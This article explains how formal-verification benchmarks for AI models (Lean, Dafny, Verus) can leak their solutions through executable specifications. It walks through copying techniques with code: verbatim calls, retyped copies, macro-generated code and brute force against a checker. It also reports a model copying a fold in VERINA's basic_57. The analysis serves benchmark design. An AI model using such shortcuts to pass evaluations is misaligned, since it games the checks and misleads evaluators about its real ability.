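# Executable specifications copied as implementations in AI verified-programming benchmarks

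## What a verified-programming task contains

Formal verification means writing a machine-checkable proof that a program meets a formal specification, which states what the program must do. The proof covers every permitted input, whereas tests cover only the inputs that were tried. Engineers have verified a few critical pieces of software this way, including the CompCert C compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel. The work is slow, and *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 20 person-years for seL4. Large language models might reduce this work, and researchers have built benchmarks to measure by how much. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *vericoding* for the task in which a model receives a formal specification and returns a program with a proof that the program meets it.

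A specification must define the correct answer, and one way to do this is with a function that computes it. If that function can run, a model can submit it as the requested program instead of writing its own, with almost nothing left to prove. Whether this works depends on what the proof checker checks and which parts of a specification count as runnable code.

### Specification, implementation, proof

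The *specification* is the formal statement of what a program must do. It usually consists of a precondition, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition, which relates the inputs to the output. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) gives the example of removing the element at position k from an array of integers. The precondition is that k is smaller than the length of the array. The postcondition has three clauses: the result is one element shorter than the input, every element before position k is unchanged, and every element from position k onwards equals the input element one place further along. If the array is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and k is 2, counting from zero, only 1, 2, 4, 5 satisfies all three clauses. The array 1, 2, 4 is too short, 2, 2, 4, 5 has the wrong first element, and 1, 2, 4, 4 has the wrong last one.

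The *implementation* is the runnable program. In this example, it is a single call to a library function that deletes an array element. The postcondition does not refer to that function, and a loop that copies the remaining elements one by one would also satisfy it.

The *proof* shows that whenever the input satisfies the precondition, the implementation's output satisfies the postcondition. For a program with a loop, the central part of the proof is usually a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of searching a sorted list for the first element that is at least as large as a target. The invariant is that every element to the left of the current position is smaller than the target. When the loop stops, most of the postcondition follows from the invariant.

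A successful check establishes that the implementation meets the specification on all permitted inputs, which is much more than a test suite can establish. A model that writes a correct program but no acceptable proof gets no credit. But the check establishes nothing about anything the specification leaves out. Bubble sort and merge sort both meet the usual specification of sorting, as Zhao and colleagues point out, although bubble sort is far slower on long lists. The check also doesn't show which algorithm the task's author had in mind or where the program came from.

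The check also doesn't establish that the specification captures the intended task. Zhao and colleagues found an example in the Vericoding benchmark, where the task is to compute the length of the longest increasing subsequence of an array. In the Dafny and Verus versions, the postcondition requires only that the result lie between zero and the length of the array, so a program that always returns zero passes. Here, as with a copied specification, the tools work correctly and the proof is valid, but the theorem proved is not the one the task was meant to test.

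### Lean, Dafny and Verus

The benchmarks use three verification systems, which differ in who has to find the proof and in how they separate logic from runnable code.

Lean is both an interactive theorem prover and a full programming language. Whoever writes the program, human or model, must also find the proof and write it as a script of *tactics*, commands that transform the statement to be proved until nothing remains to prove. A small trusted core called the kernel checks the result. This is hard for models, and Zhao and colleagues observed that models often cite lemmas that do not exist. Lean uses types to separate logic from computation. According to Lean's reference manual, the type `Bool` contains the two truth values that a program can compute, while the type `Prop` contains statements to be proved. The compiler erases propositions and their proofs. A program cannot in general branch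 on a proposition, since otherwise it could branch on whether the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true.

However, many propositions, such as 2 = 2, are *decidable*, which means that Lean has a procedure that computes whether they are true. Lean will convert such a proposition into a `Bool` where a program needs one, so writing a condition in `Prop` does not by itself stop a program from running it. A specification may also contain auxiliary functions that return numbers or lists. The distinction between `Prop` and `Bool` concerns only truth values, so it does not apply to these functions, which in Lean are normally ordinary code that an implementation can call.

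Dafny is a programming language designed for verification. The programmer writes the precondition and postcondition into the header of a procedure and adds hints, mainly loop invariants and assertions. An *SMT solver*, a program that searches automatically for proofs of logical formulas about numbers, arrays and the like, then tries to complete the proof. If it runs forever or returns "unknown", the programmer has to supply better hints. Dafny separates logic from computation by marking some of the code as *ghost*. *The Spirit of Ghost Code* (Filliâtre, Gondelman and Paskevich, 2016) describes ghost code as code added for specification that can be erased without any observable difference in what the program does. Ordinary code therefore cannot use a ghost value to compute its result.

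Dafny 4 made functions runnable by default. According to the Dafny FAQ, `function` in version 3 declared a ghost function, and programmers had to write `function method` to get a runnable one. In version 4, `function` declares a runnable function, and programmers have to write `ghost function` to get a ghost one. An implementation can therefore call a specification helper written in current Dafny unless its author marks the helper as ghost.

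Verus verifies programs in Rust, a language for systems software such as operating systems. It also relies on an SMT solver, but the programmer has more to write because the code needs explicit conversions between Rust's fixed-width numbers and the specification's mathematical integers. Of the three, Verus separates logic from computation most explicitly. Verus' *Specification code, proof code, executable code* describes three modes of function: `spec` for specifications, `proof` for proofs and `exec`, the default, for the code that runs. An `exec` function may refer to a `spec` function in its invariants and assertions but may not use one to compute its output. Verus removes `spec` functions when it compiles the program. Verus' *Ghost Erasure* gives the example of a module that imports a `spec` function and fails to compile because the compiler can't find a definition with that name.

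### Functional and relational specifications

Suppose that the task is to sort a list of integers xs. One specification reads:

- result equals sort(xs).

Another reads:

- result is in ascending order and is a permutation of xs.

The first is a *functional* specification, which defines the output as the result of a named function. "Functional" here does not refer to functional programming. The specification is meaningful only if `sort` is defined, either in the same file or in a library. The second is a *relational* specification, which describes the acceptable outputs for a given input but not how to find one.

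The two specifications are logically equivalent for lists of integers, since a list of integers has only one ascending arrangement and both accept exactly that result. However, the first contains, or points to, a complete sorting algorithm, whereas writing a program from the second requires thinking of one.

A functional specification is *executable* only if it contains a function that can be run to compute the required output. If `sort` is a ghost function in Dafny or a `spec` function in Verus, the implementation cannot call it, but a model can still read it and rewrite the same algorithm as ordinary code. The wider term *specification leakage* covers any case in which the implementation can be read directly from the specification, whether or not the specification can run.

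Leakage comes in degrees. Bursuc and colleagues expect some of it in nearly every specification, "if not the full implementation, then at least the spirit of it", and they hold specification writers responsible for limiting it, rather than the models that use it. This seems reasonable, since it would be strange to require that a postcondition give no hint about how to satisfy it. But a benchmark has to avoid specifications that give away the whole solution to anyone who reads them.

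### One task from top to bottom

Bursuc and colleagues show one of their tasks in both Lean and Verus. The task is to write a function `add` that adds two binary numbers, each given as a list of zeros and ones with the least significant digit first. The task file has some parts filled in and others left empty.

| Part of the task | In Lean | In Verus | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions: `valid_bitstr` (every entry is 0 or 1) and `str2int` (the number that the digits represent) | ordinary definitions | `spec` functions | fixed |
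| Space for helper functions and lemmas | own section | own section | blank |
| Name, input types and output type of `add` | lists of integers | vectors of 8-bit integers | fixed |
| Precondition and postcondition | a theorem about `add` | `requires` and `ensures` clauses in the header of `add` | fixed |
| Body of `add` | placeholder | placeholder | blank |
| Proof | placeholder below the theorem | goes into the body, between the lines of code | blank |

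The precondition is that both inputs are valid digit lists. The postcondition is that the output is also a valid digit list and represents the sum of the numbers that the inputs represent. This relational specification allows more than one answer. Adding 1, 1 (three) to 1 (one) may give 0, 0, 1 (four) or 0, 0, 1, 0, which is also four but has an extra zero in the highest place.

In Lean, the placeholder is the word `sorry`, which makes Lean accept an unfinished piece for the time being. In Verus, the placeholder assumes something false, from which anything follows. An answer that still contained either would prove nothing, so Bursuc and colleagues run a script to check each answer for such bypasses before counting it as a success. They also keep the model from altering the fixed parts. They anticipated that a model might open a comment in one blank field and close it in the next, which would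 turn the fixed text in between into a comment, but they report that this never happened.

Benchmarks differ in what they show the model. In the Vericoding experiments, the model sees the definitions and the specification, normally without an English description. If its answer fails, it sees the error messages and may try again, for up to five attempts in total on most tasks. The benchmark withholds unit tests because a model could use them to write a program that handles only the tested inputs. Zhao and colleagues supply an English description as well as the incomplete file, and allow most models 15 rounds of repair. VERINA always gives the model a description and the function's signature (its name and types), and the experimenter can choose whether to add the specification when asking for code.

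The `add` task also shows that the same specification can supply more of the implementation in one language than in another. In Lean, `str2int` is an ordinary function, so an implementation may call it on both inputs and add the results. The model must still write the conversion from a number back into digits and prove it correct. In Verus, `str2int` is a `spec` function, so executable code cannot call it. If the Lean file had also contained a function from numbers to digits, the body of `add` could have used existing functions to convert the inputs, add them, and convert the sum back.

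### Four benchmarks

CLEVER contains 161 Lean problems adapted from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. Thakur and colleagues could not carry the other three over into Lean and its libraries. People wrote all the specifications by hand, which took an average of 25 minutes each, plus 15 minutes for review. The model must write its own specification that matches the handwritten one before it writes the program.

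VERINA contains 189 problems, also in Lean. Ye and colleagues translated 49 of them by hand from a Dafny version of MBPP, another set of beginners' Python exercises. They translated 59 more from a second Dafny benchmark with the help of a language model. The other 81 come from students in a course on theorem proving, who took many of them from programming-contest sites. Every model tested scored lower on these 81 than on the translated problems.

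Vericoding is by far the largest benchmark, with 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. Bursuc and colleagues collected them from existing verification benchmarks, sets of Python exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and used language models to translate many of them from one language to another. After compiling, formatting and checking the files, they kept 10,868 for experiments. More than half of the Lean specifications come from FVAPPS, where a fully automatic pipeline generated them. Vericoding also includes the problems from CLEVER and VERINA, but not the task of writing a specification, so results on the three benchmarks are not independent evidence.

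AlgoVeri focuses on depth instead, with 77 textbook algorithms and data-structure operations, such as balanced-search-tree insertion and maximum flow, each presented in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Experts in formal methods wrote the specifications to mean the same thing in all three languages. Any correct sorting algorithm can satisfy the same input-output specification, so Zhao and colleagues add an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads each verified program and decides whether it uses the algorithm named in the description.

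## How a copied specification passes the checker

A model can copy its answer from a specification in several ways. A *verbatim call* runs the specification's own function on the input and returns the result. A *retyped copy* repeats the function's definition under a new name. A *wrapper* adds an outer layer, such as a procedure with a local variable and a return statement, around a call or copied expression that computes the entire result. Any of these can come with a valid proof. The language determines which of them a model can use and how much it still has to prove.

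### Two programs for the Fibonacci numbers

The Fibonacci numbers are a convenient example because their usual definition is itself a program, and a very slow one. They start with F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1, and every later number is the sum of the two before it: 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. A specification can express this as a recursive function `fib`, which returns n if n is 0 or 1 and otherwise returns `fib(n-2) + fib(n-1)`. The postcondition is then:

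- result = fib(n).

If `fib` runs as a program, it computes the same values over and over. F(5) requires F(3) and F(4), and F(4) requires F(3) again. Let C(n) be the number of calls needed for input n, including the first one. Then C(0) = C(1) = 1, and for larger n

C(n) = 1 + C(n−2) + C(n−1).

Adding 1 to both sides gives C(n) + 1 = (C(n−2) + 1) + (C(n−1) + 1), so the numbers C(n) + 1 obey the Fibonacci rule too. They start with 2 and 2, which is twice F(1) and twice F(2). Therefore C(n) + 1 = 2F(n+1), and

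C(n) = 2F(n+1) − 1.

This comes to 15 calls for n = 5 and 331,160,281 calls for n = 40. A loop that stores only the last two numbers and adds them at each step needs about 40 additions for n = 40.

Both programs satisfy the postcondition for every n. The verifier must also prove that the program terminates, and the naive recursion does because its argument gets smaller with every call. Running time doesn't affect the proof, and the verifier never runs the program. A copy of the definition is therefore a correct answer to the task as written. But if the task was meant to test whether a model could write the loop and find its invariant, the copy provides no evidence either way.

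### Lean: the proof is one word

Here is the whole exercise in Lean, where `Nat` is the type of natural numbers:

```
def fib : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | 1 => 1
  | n + 2 => fib n + fib (n + 1)

def solution (n : Nat) : Nat := fib n

theorem solution_correct (n : Nat) : solution n = fib n := rfl
```

The task includes the definition of `fib` and the statement of the theorem. The model supplies only `fib n` as the body of `solution` and `rfl` as the proof. The name `rfl` stands for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. To check the proof, Lean replaces `solution n` with its definition, `fib n`, and finds the same expression on both sides of the equation.

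This check does not depend on how `fib` works. If `fib` computed the maximum flow through a network, the proof would still be `rfl`. The difficulty of the algorithm, which benchmarks are meant to vary from task to task, therefore has no effect on the difficulty of the proof.

A postcondition is often somewhat more complicated than a single equation. It may have several clauses or rearrange the equation. The model can then unfold the definition of its solution and use `simp`, a tactic that simplifies a statement by applying known facts. One such step is often enough when the solution calls the specification verbatim, because unfolding puts the copied expression wherever the postcondition mentions the result.

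A retyped copy may take slightly more work to prove correct in Lean. If the model writes out the same recursion under the name `myFib`, it can prove by induction that `myFib n` equals `fib n`. The two functions agree on 0 and 1. For larger n, each function adds its own values at the two preceding numbers, and those values agree by the induction hypothesis. The proof takes a few lines and is the same for almost any recursive definition.

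The fast program is harder to verify. In Lean, a natural way to write it is with a helper function `go k a b`, which returns a if k is 0 and otherwise calls `go (k-1) b (a+b)`. The solution is `go n 0 1`. Induction on n does not work directly for the equation `go n 0 1 = fib n`, because after one step the last two arguments are no longer 0 and 1. The model has to find a more general statement:

- For all i and k, go k F(i) F(i+1) = F(i+k).

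This statement follows by induction on k, and setting i to 0 gives the result. Finding the statement takes the same kind of insight as finding a loop invariant. If the only goal is a verified answer, it makes more sense to copy the specification, because the better program is harder to prove correct and earns no extra credit.

However, a verbatim call doesn't always produce a slow program. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, has its own Fibonacci function, `Nat.fib`. According to its documentation, the function uses a stream iterator because this performs better than naive recursion. If a postcondition refers to `Nat.fib`, a model that copies the call gets the faster program without having to devise it. A program's speed therefore doesn't reliably show whether the model copied the specification or found an algorithm.

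### Counting the elements below a threshold

A real example comes from the experiments in *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a system that generates verified imperative code, meaning code that works by changing the values of variables, usually in loops. Gloeckle and colleagues translated the tasks in VERINA into Velvet, a language for such code that runs inside Lean. One model returned a program for the VERINA task `basic_57`, which is to count the integers in an array that are smaller than a given threshold.

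The postcondition contains this expression, called c from here on:

```
numbers.foldl (fun count n => if n < threshold then count + 1 else count) 0
```

`foldl` is a *fold*. It goes through the array from left to right and updates a running value. Here the value starts at 0 and goes up by one whenever the current element is below the threshold. For the array 4, 9, 2, 7 and the threshold 5, the value goes from 0 to 1, stays at 1, goes to 2 and stays at 2. The expression c is therefore a complete program for the task.

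The postcondition does not have the form result = c, though. It reads:

- result − c = 0, and c − result = 0.

The postcondition needs both clauses to ensure that the result equals c. Either clause would be enough if the result and c were integers, but they are natural numbers, and subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 5 − 3 is 2 but 3 − 5 is 0. The equation result − c = 0 therefore means only that the result is *at most* c, and on its own it would accept a program that always returned 0. The equation c − result = 0 means only that the result is *at least* c, and on its own it would accept any large enough number.

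The postcondition is a roundabout way of writing result = c. The model's program copies the fold from the specification, assigns it to a variable called `res`, and returns `res`. After Lean substitutes the program's output for the result, both clauses become c − c = 0. Lean's library already contains this fact for every natural number c, so one simplification finishes the proof. Gloeckle and colleagues describe the proof in such cases as reducing to reflexivity.

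The subtractions don't hide the fold, which appears in full twice. A model can copy it without interpreting truncated subtraction, by finding the only expression in the postcondition that turns the inputs into a count.

The task seems to call for a loop with a counter. Its invariant would be that after i steps the counter equals the fold over the first i elements. The proof would have to show that extending the fold by one element adds one to the count if that element is below the threshold and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The copy has no loop, so it needs no invariant. Velvet permits the copy because its programs may use any pure Lean function, a loophole Gloeckle and colleagues call functional leakage.

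The copied program is efficient in this case, since a fold reads each element once, as the loop would, and many programmers would prefer it in ordinary work. The only problem is that an evaluator can't learn from it whether the model can write and verify a loop. Gloeckle and colleagues consider this kind of leakage common in VERINA and warn that it makes the benchmark's results harder to interpret.

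### Dafny: one keyword decides

In Dafny, the verbatim call looks much as it does in Lean:

```
function Fib(k: nat): nat {
  if k <= 1 then k else Fib(k - 1) + Fib(k - 2)
}

method ComputeFib(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r == Fib(n)
{
  r := Fib(n);
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is the postcondition, and the model supplies only the assignment in the last pair of braces. After this assignment, `r` equals `Fib(n)`, as the postcondition requires. The solver needs no invariants, assertions or other hints.

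Dafny 3 would reject this program because `function` declares a ghost function in that version. Moving a specification from Dafny 3 to Dafny 4 can therefore let an implementation call it directly, unless someone changes `function` to `ghost function`.

Dafny can also hide a function's body from the verifier, but this doesn't stop a model from copying the specification. According to the Dafny reference manual, a programmer hides the body with a `hide` statement or the keyword `opaque`, which can speed up a proof that doesn't need the definition. The proof of a verbatim call doesn't need it, because after the assignment r equals `Fib(n)` however `Fib` is defined. The proof of the loop does, so a model that writes the loop would first have to reveal the function again. Hiding the body would therefore hinder only the model that writes its own program.

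If the task's author declares `Fib` as a ghost function, a model can still retype it:

```
method ComputeFib(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r == Fib(n)
{
  if n < 2 { return n; }
  var a := ComputeFib(n - 2);
  var b := ComputeFib(n - 1);
  return a + b;
}
```

This program calls itself and refers to the ghost function `Fib` only in the postcondition, where ghost functions are allowed. When Dafny checks the body, it can assume the postcondition for each of the two inner calls, because their arguments are smaller than n. So a equals `Fib(n-2)` and b equals `Fib(n-1)`, and their sum is `Fib(n)` by definition. This is a proof by induction, but the model doesn't have to write it down. The Dafny manual gives a similar example with the factorial function, where Dafny proves from the recursive body alone that the result is at least 1.

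The same manual computes the numbers with a loop. Rewritten with `while`, it looks like this:

```
var i, cur, next := 0, 0, 1;
while i < n
  invariant i <= n && cur == Fib(i) && next == Fib(i + 1)
{
  i, cur, next := i + 1, next, cur + next;
}
return cur;
```

At the start, `i` is 0, `cur` is F(0) and `next` is F(1). Each pass moves `next` into `cur` and puts the sum of the old values into `next`. If `cur` and `next` were F(i) and F(i+1) before the pass, they are F(i+1) and F(i+2) after it, so the invariant still holds when `i` increases by one. When `i` reaches n, `cur` is F(n). For Fibonacci, then, proving the fast program takes only one more line than proving the copy. The difference grows with the complexity of the algorithm. An invariant for balancing a search tree is hard to write, whereas retyping a recursive definition still mostly means following its branches.

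In the manual, the loop is part of a *function by method*, a Dafny declaration with two bodies. The verifier uses the function body as the definition, and the compiler runs the method body. Dafny automatically gives the method body the postcondition that its result equals the function's value, and it accepts the declaration only if this holds. Programmers can therefore reason about the simple recursion and run the fast loop.

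A specification function with two bodies would give away more of a benchmark task than an ordinary runnable one, because the task's author would have supplied the efficient algorithm, its invariant and its proof. The model could write `r := Fib(n)` as before, and the compiled program would run the loop. The author could instead write the slow definition as a ghost function and leave the model to find the fast body, but the model could still retype the slow definition as its implementation.

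### Verus: machine integers and overflow

In Verus, the verbatim call fails with the error "cannot call function with mode spec", according to Verus' *Ghost code vs. exec code*.

The types are a further obstacle. In Verus' *Devising Loop Invariants*, the specification is a recursive function `fib` that takes and returns a `nat`, a natural number of any size. Verus' *Integer types* explains that `nat` and `int`, the type for all integers, exist only in ghost code. Running code has to use fixed-width types such as `u64`, which holds whole numbers from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1. Addition in a specification never overflows, but Verus reports an error for any addition in running code unless it can prove that the sum fits.

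The largest Fibonacci number that fits into a `u64` is F(93). The postcondition result = fib(n) would therefore be impossible to satisfy for all inputs of type `u64`, and the example includes a precondition that fib(n) must fit. Under these conditions, a retyped copy could look like this:

```
fn fib_copy(n: u64) -> (r: u64)
    requires u64::MAX >= fib(n as nat),
    ensures r == fib(n as nat),
    decreases n,
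{
    if n < 2 { return n; }
    fib_copy(n - 2) + fib_copy(n - 1)
}
```

The words `n as nat` convert the machine integer into a mathematical one for use in the specification, and `decreases n` gives the quantity Verus uses to prove that the recursion ends. Verus has more to prove than Dafny does. The subtractions must not go below zero, which holds because n is at least 2 at that point. Each inner call must satisfy the precondition, so fib(n−2) and fib(n−1) must both fit into a `u64`. Their sum must fit too.

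All of this follows from applying the definition once. Since fib(n) = fib(n−2) + fib(n−1) and neither term is negative, neither can exceed fib(n). The precondition guarantees that fib(n) fits, so both terms and their sum fit too. If the solver doesn't apply the definition on its own, the programmer can add the equation to the code as an assertion.

The loop is considerably harder to verify, and Verus' *Devising Loop Invariants* develops the proof in stages. The variables `prev` and `cur` hold two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, and `i` counts up to n. Without invariants, Verus reports that the postcondition might fail and that the addition might overflow. The proof needs the invariant that `cur` equals fib(i). It also needs i to equal n when the loop ends, which requires the invariant that i never exceeds n. Another invariant relates `prev` to fib(i−1), and another repeats the precondition,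 because facts from outside the loop don't automatically carry over into it.

Even then, Verus can't rule out overflow. The precondition covers only fib(n), but the loop computes fib(i) for every smaller i. These values are obviously no larger than fib(n), but the solver needs a proof that the sequence never decreases. The programmer has to state this as a lemma, prove it by induction with two uses of the induction hypothesis, and invoke it inside the loop. The recursive copy doesn't need the lemma because each call only requires comparing fib(n) with the two values before it.

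Verus' *Proving Absence of Overflow* describes an alternative to the lemma: the standard library type `CheckedU64`, which records at run time whether an overflow has occurred and tracks the true value in ghost code. With this type, the loop verifies without the lemma but runs slightly slower and uses slightly more memory. The program can also drop the precondition if it returns a special value whenever fib(n) is too large. This narrows the gap between the two programs, but the loop still needs its invariants.

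Verus's rules make copying a specification more work than it is in Lean or Dafny, but writing the better program takes even more work. Verus would accept the recursive copy, whose proof covers every n the precondition permits, up to 93. For n = 93, the copy would make about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ calls, which would take more than 1,200 years at a billion calls per second.

### Generating the copy automatically

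Verus even contains tools that translate specification functions into running code, so that programmers don't have to write the same simple function twice when they need it in both a specification and a program. Verus' *Producing executable code from spec functions with the exec_spec! macro* describes one such tool, a macro, which is a command that generates code during compilation. For each `spec` function the programmer places inside it, the macro generates a running function with the prefix `exec_` and a proof that the two agree.

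The guide's example is a function `on_line`, which checks whether every point in a sequence has equal x- and y-coordinates. The specification expresses this with a quantifier over all indices of the sequence. A computer can't run a quantifier directly, so the macro turns it into a loop. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) prints a simplified version of the generated code. It starts with the answer "true", compares the coordinates of one point after another, and at the first mismatch changes the answer to "false" and stops. The macro also replaces mathematical sequences with Rust's vectors or slices and gives each user-defined type an executable version.

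According to Verus' *exec_spec_verified*, the reference page for the macro that includes proofs, the function generated from `f` has the postcondition that its result corresponds to the value of `f` on the corresponding input. A postcondition of the form `result = f(x)` requires such a function. If a benchmark contained a specification of this form that the macro supported, a model could use the macro to generate the implementation and most of its proof.

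Benchmarks usually fix the text of the specification, so the model can't wrap it in the macro. It would have to paste a second copy of the definition into the space for helper functions, apply the macro to the copy, and prove that the copy agrees with the original. If both have the same text, the proof is another short induction.

The macro is of limited help for Fibonacci. It supports recursion but neither `nat` nor `int`, so the model would first have to write a `u64` version of `fib` and prove that it agrees with the original as long as the numbers fit. The macro would also have to prove that the generated addition never overflows, but it does overflow at n = 94, and the documented form of the generated function has no precondition to exclude that input. Retyping the function by hand is easier. The macro is better suited to specifications that already use machine integers and contain nothing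 harder to translate than bounded quantifiers.

A second Verus macro, *exec_spec_unverified*, generates the same kind of code without the proofs. The specifications of the generated functions are *trusted*, meaning that Verus assumes they hold without proving them. This would be a flaw in a benchmark, because a model could call a generated function and rely on a postcondition that nobody had proved. With the first macro, the proof is legitimate, even if it is uninformative. Benchmarks that search answers for unproved assumptions would need to search for *exec_spec_unverified* as well.

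Agarwal and colleagues use the unverified macro for a different purpose, where it does no harm. They ask models to write Verus specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, then check each specification by compiling it into a Rust function and running it on test cases. They skip the proofs because the verifier sometimes fails to prove that the generated code matches the specification, even when the code is fine for testing. If the code overflows, the program stops with an error.

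In their results, at least one of the six models wrote a specification that passed all the tests and that the extended macro could compile for at least 86% of the problems. Most contest problems therefore seem to have a specification that can run. But these specifications take both an input and an output, and return true or false. They can check a given answer, but they are not executable specifications in the sense of containing a function that computes the output.

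A checker of this kind can still be turned into a solution if there are few possible answers. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted array of up to 200,000 elements, or to return −1 if the number isn't there. A program could try all 200,001 possible outputs and return the first one that the checker accepts. At worst this would take tens of billions of steps, compared with about 18 for a binary search. The model would also have to prove that some output always passes. This isn't strictly copying, because the model has added a search, but the addition is very small.

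### Why the ghost boundary does not prevent copying

Ghost code is kept separate from running code so that the compiler can delete the ghost code. This only requires stopping the program from *calling* ghost functions. The separation wasn't designed to hide a ghost function's text, and it could hardly do so, because the model has to read the specification to satisfy it.

The boundary does make some copies fail. Some operations in Verus specifications look like ordinary arithmetic but follow different rules. Verus rounds division so that the remainder is never negative, whereas Rust drops the fractional part, so −7 divided by 2 is −4 with remainder 1 in a specification but −3 with remainder −1 in Rust. A model that copies such a division word for word gets a different function, and the proof fails on negative inputs. Verus also allows division by zero in ghost code, where the result is an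 unspecified integer, but in running code the divisor must be proved nonzero. Reading past the end of a sequence is similarly harmless in a specification, where it yields an arbitrary value.

Such differences require some care, but not a new algorithm. A model proficient in Rust can add the missing checks and adjust the division. The error messages show where the copy fails, and most benchmarks allow several attempts.

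A more serious obstacle is a definition that no program could follow step by step. For example, ghost code may quantify over all integers, or define a number as the smallest one with a certain property, with no limit on the search. The macros support only quantifiers with stated bounds, because the generated loop has to end. If a specification really depends on an unbounded quantifier, the copier has to find another way to compute the answer, which is much closer to what the benchmark is meant to test.

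But a task's author has to choose such a definition, because the keyword `ghost` and the mode `spec` allow it without requiring it. The recursive Fibonacci function is still an algorithm whichever keyword precedes it. CLEVER replaces this function with an inductive relation between n and F(n), but Gloeckle and colleagues observe that the recursive program is easy to recover from that as well. The ghost boundary means that copying the specification requires translating it instead of just calling it, but translating a definition this short takes only a few lines.

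## Why benchmark specifications come to be executable

Benchmark authors know that a specification can reveal the program. Ye and colleagues report that they wrote all of VERINA's specifications so that a model couldn't use them directly as code. Yet the postcondition of VERINA's counting task `basic_57` includes the finished program twice. Some of these cases may be oversights, but authors also have good reasons to want a specification that runs, mainly so that they can test it.

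### Testing a specification

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so someone has to check the specification for mistakes. This matters most when a model wrote the specification. In one of VERINA's tasks, a model reads an English description and writes a precondition and a postcondition, which Ye and colleagues compare with a reference pair.

Let P and Q be the reference precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the model's. The comparison uses four implications, which must hold for every input x and output y:

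| | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | P(x) ⇒ P′(x) | P′(x) ⇒ P(x) |
| Postcondition | P(x) and Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y) | P(x) and Q(x, y) ⇒ Q′(x, y) |

A *sound* specification accepts only correct programs, and a *complete* one accepts all correct programs. Loosening a precondition makes a specification harder to satisfy, unlike loosening a postcondition, because the program must handle more inputs. For example, in the task of removing the element at position k from an array of length n, the reference precondition is k < n. If the model writes k < n − 1, its precondition is unsound because the specification then accepts programs that mishandle the last element. If it writes k < n + 1, its precondition is incomplete because the specification can then reject a correct program for not handling a position past the end.

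Ye and colleagues first try to prove the implications, using language models as provers. They had OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 write specifications, then had both models attempt the proofs. No combination of writer and prover proved more than 3.7% of the specifications sound and complete. Tests, by contrast, classified 51.0% of o4-mini's specifications and 41.6% of Claude's as sound and complete. Whenever a proof succeeded, the tests gave the same result. Ye and colleagues also inspected 20 random cases in which the tests accepted a specification and the provers had failed, and found the tests right every time. With a sample this small, tests that were wrong one time in ten would still appear right in every case about 12% of the time. Nearly all the grading in these experiments relied on tests, though both provers date from 2025 and Ye and colleagues expect better ones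 to settle more cases.

Each test consists of a concrete input and, for postconditions, an output. A complete postcondition must be true of every correct output in the tests, and a sound one must be false of every wrong output. If a model's postcondition for removing an element omits the clause about the result's length, one test with too short an output exposes the mistake.

To run such a test, Lean has to work out whether a formula is true of particular numbers. If the formula is decidable, Lean computes the answer. For example, "every element before position k is unchanged" is decidable because there are only k positions to check. For other formulas, a tool called Plausible looks for a counterexample by trying up to 1,000 sets of values for the remaining variables. In one analysis of o4-mini's specifications, direct evaluation accepted 38.7% and Plausible another 5.7%, while 7.2% remained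 undecided. Ye and colleagues observe that more capable models often write logically more complicated postconditions, which are more often left undecided. This way of grading therefore works best for conditions that Lean can compute. The reference specifications have to pass the same tests, so the people writing them also have a reason to keep them computable.

In Verus-SpecGym, Agarwal and colleagues go further and do without reference specifications, since experts would have to write one for every problem. A language model could judge the specifications instead, but it misses too many errors. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues therefore run the specifications on test cases from Codeforces. These include official tests and "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break one another's programs.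 The hacks supply most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that accepted all the valid inputs and correct outputs for 76.6% of the problems, but its specification also rejected all the invalid inputs and wrong outputs for only 57.8% of the problems.

Verus first tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects each test case. If the proof fails, the evaluator runs Rust code that a macro generated from the specification. Postconditions need this fallback especially often. The models are therefore asked to write "exec-friendly" specifications, which rules out unbounded quantifiers.

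### From checking an answer to computing it

Such a test only requires a specification that can *check* an output. But for 489 of the 581 problems in Verus-SpecGym, every input has exactly one correct output, so the obvious way to check an output is to compute the correct one and compare the two.

In one of these problems, Codeforces 2074D, the input is a list of circles centred on the x-axis, and the task is to count the points with integer coordinates that lie in at least one circle. The problem statement defines the answer without an algorithm, as the number of pairs (x, y) that satisfy an inequality for some circle, which in logic is the size of a set. But the macro's list of supported set operations doesn't include building a set from a condition, so an executable specification needs another way to count.

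Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a postcondition that cuts the circles into horizontal intervals, sorts the intervals, merges those that overlap and adds up their lengths. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one that finds the greatest height h that any circle reaches in the column at each integer x, and counts 2h + 1 points for that column. For a circle of radius 2 centered at 0 and a circle of radius 1 centered at 1, the heights in columns −2 to 2 are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the count is 1 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 13.

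Both postconditions have the form "answer = f(input)", where f is a complete program. Claude's postcondition passed all the tests. Gemini's rejected the correct answer, 13, for these two circles, so its program computes a different number. If a benchmark adopted Gemini's specification, a model that copied the program from it would get a valid proof for a program that gives the wrong answer.

### What a runnable check can lose

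Zhao and colleagues object to this way of validating specifications. They argue that turning a logical condition into a runnable check may weaken it, for example by dropping an unbounded quantifier or replacing it with a few concrete values. The maximum flow task in AlgoVeri illustrates this. A flow through a network is maximal if no valid flow carries more. If the amounts can be fractions, there are infinitely many valid flows, and a test can compare the result with only some of them. Suppose a network has two separate routes, each with a capacity of 1, so the maximum is 2. If the test compares the result only with flows that use a single route, a result of 1 passes.

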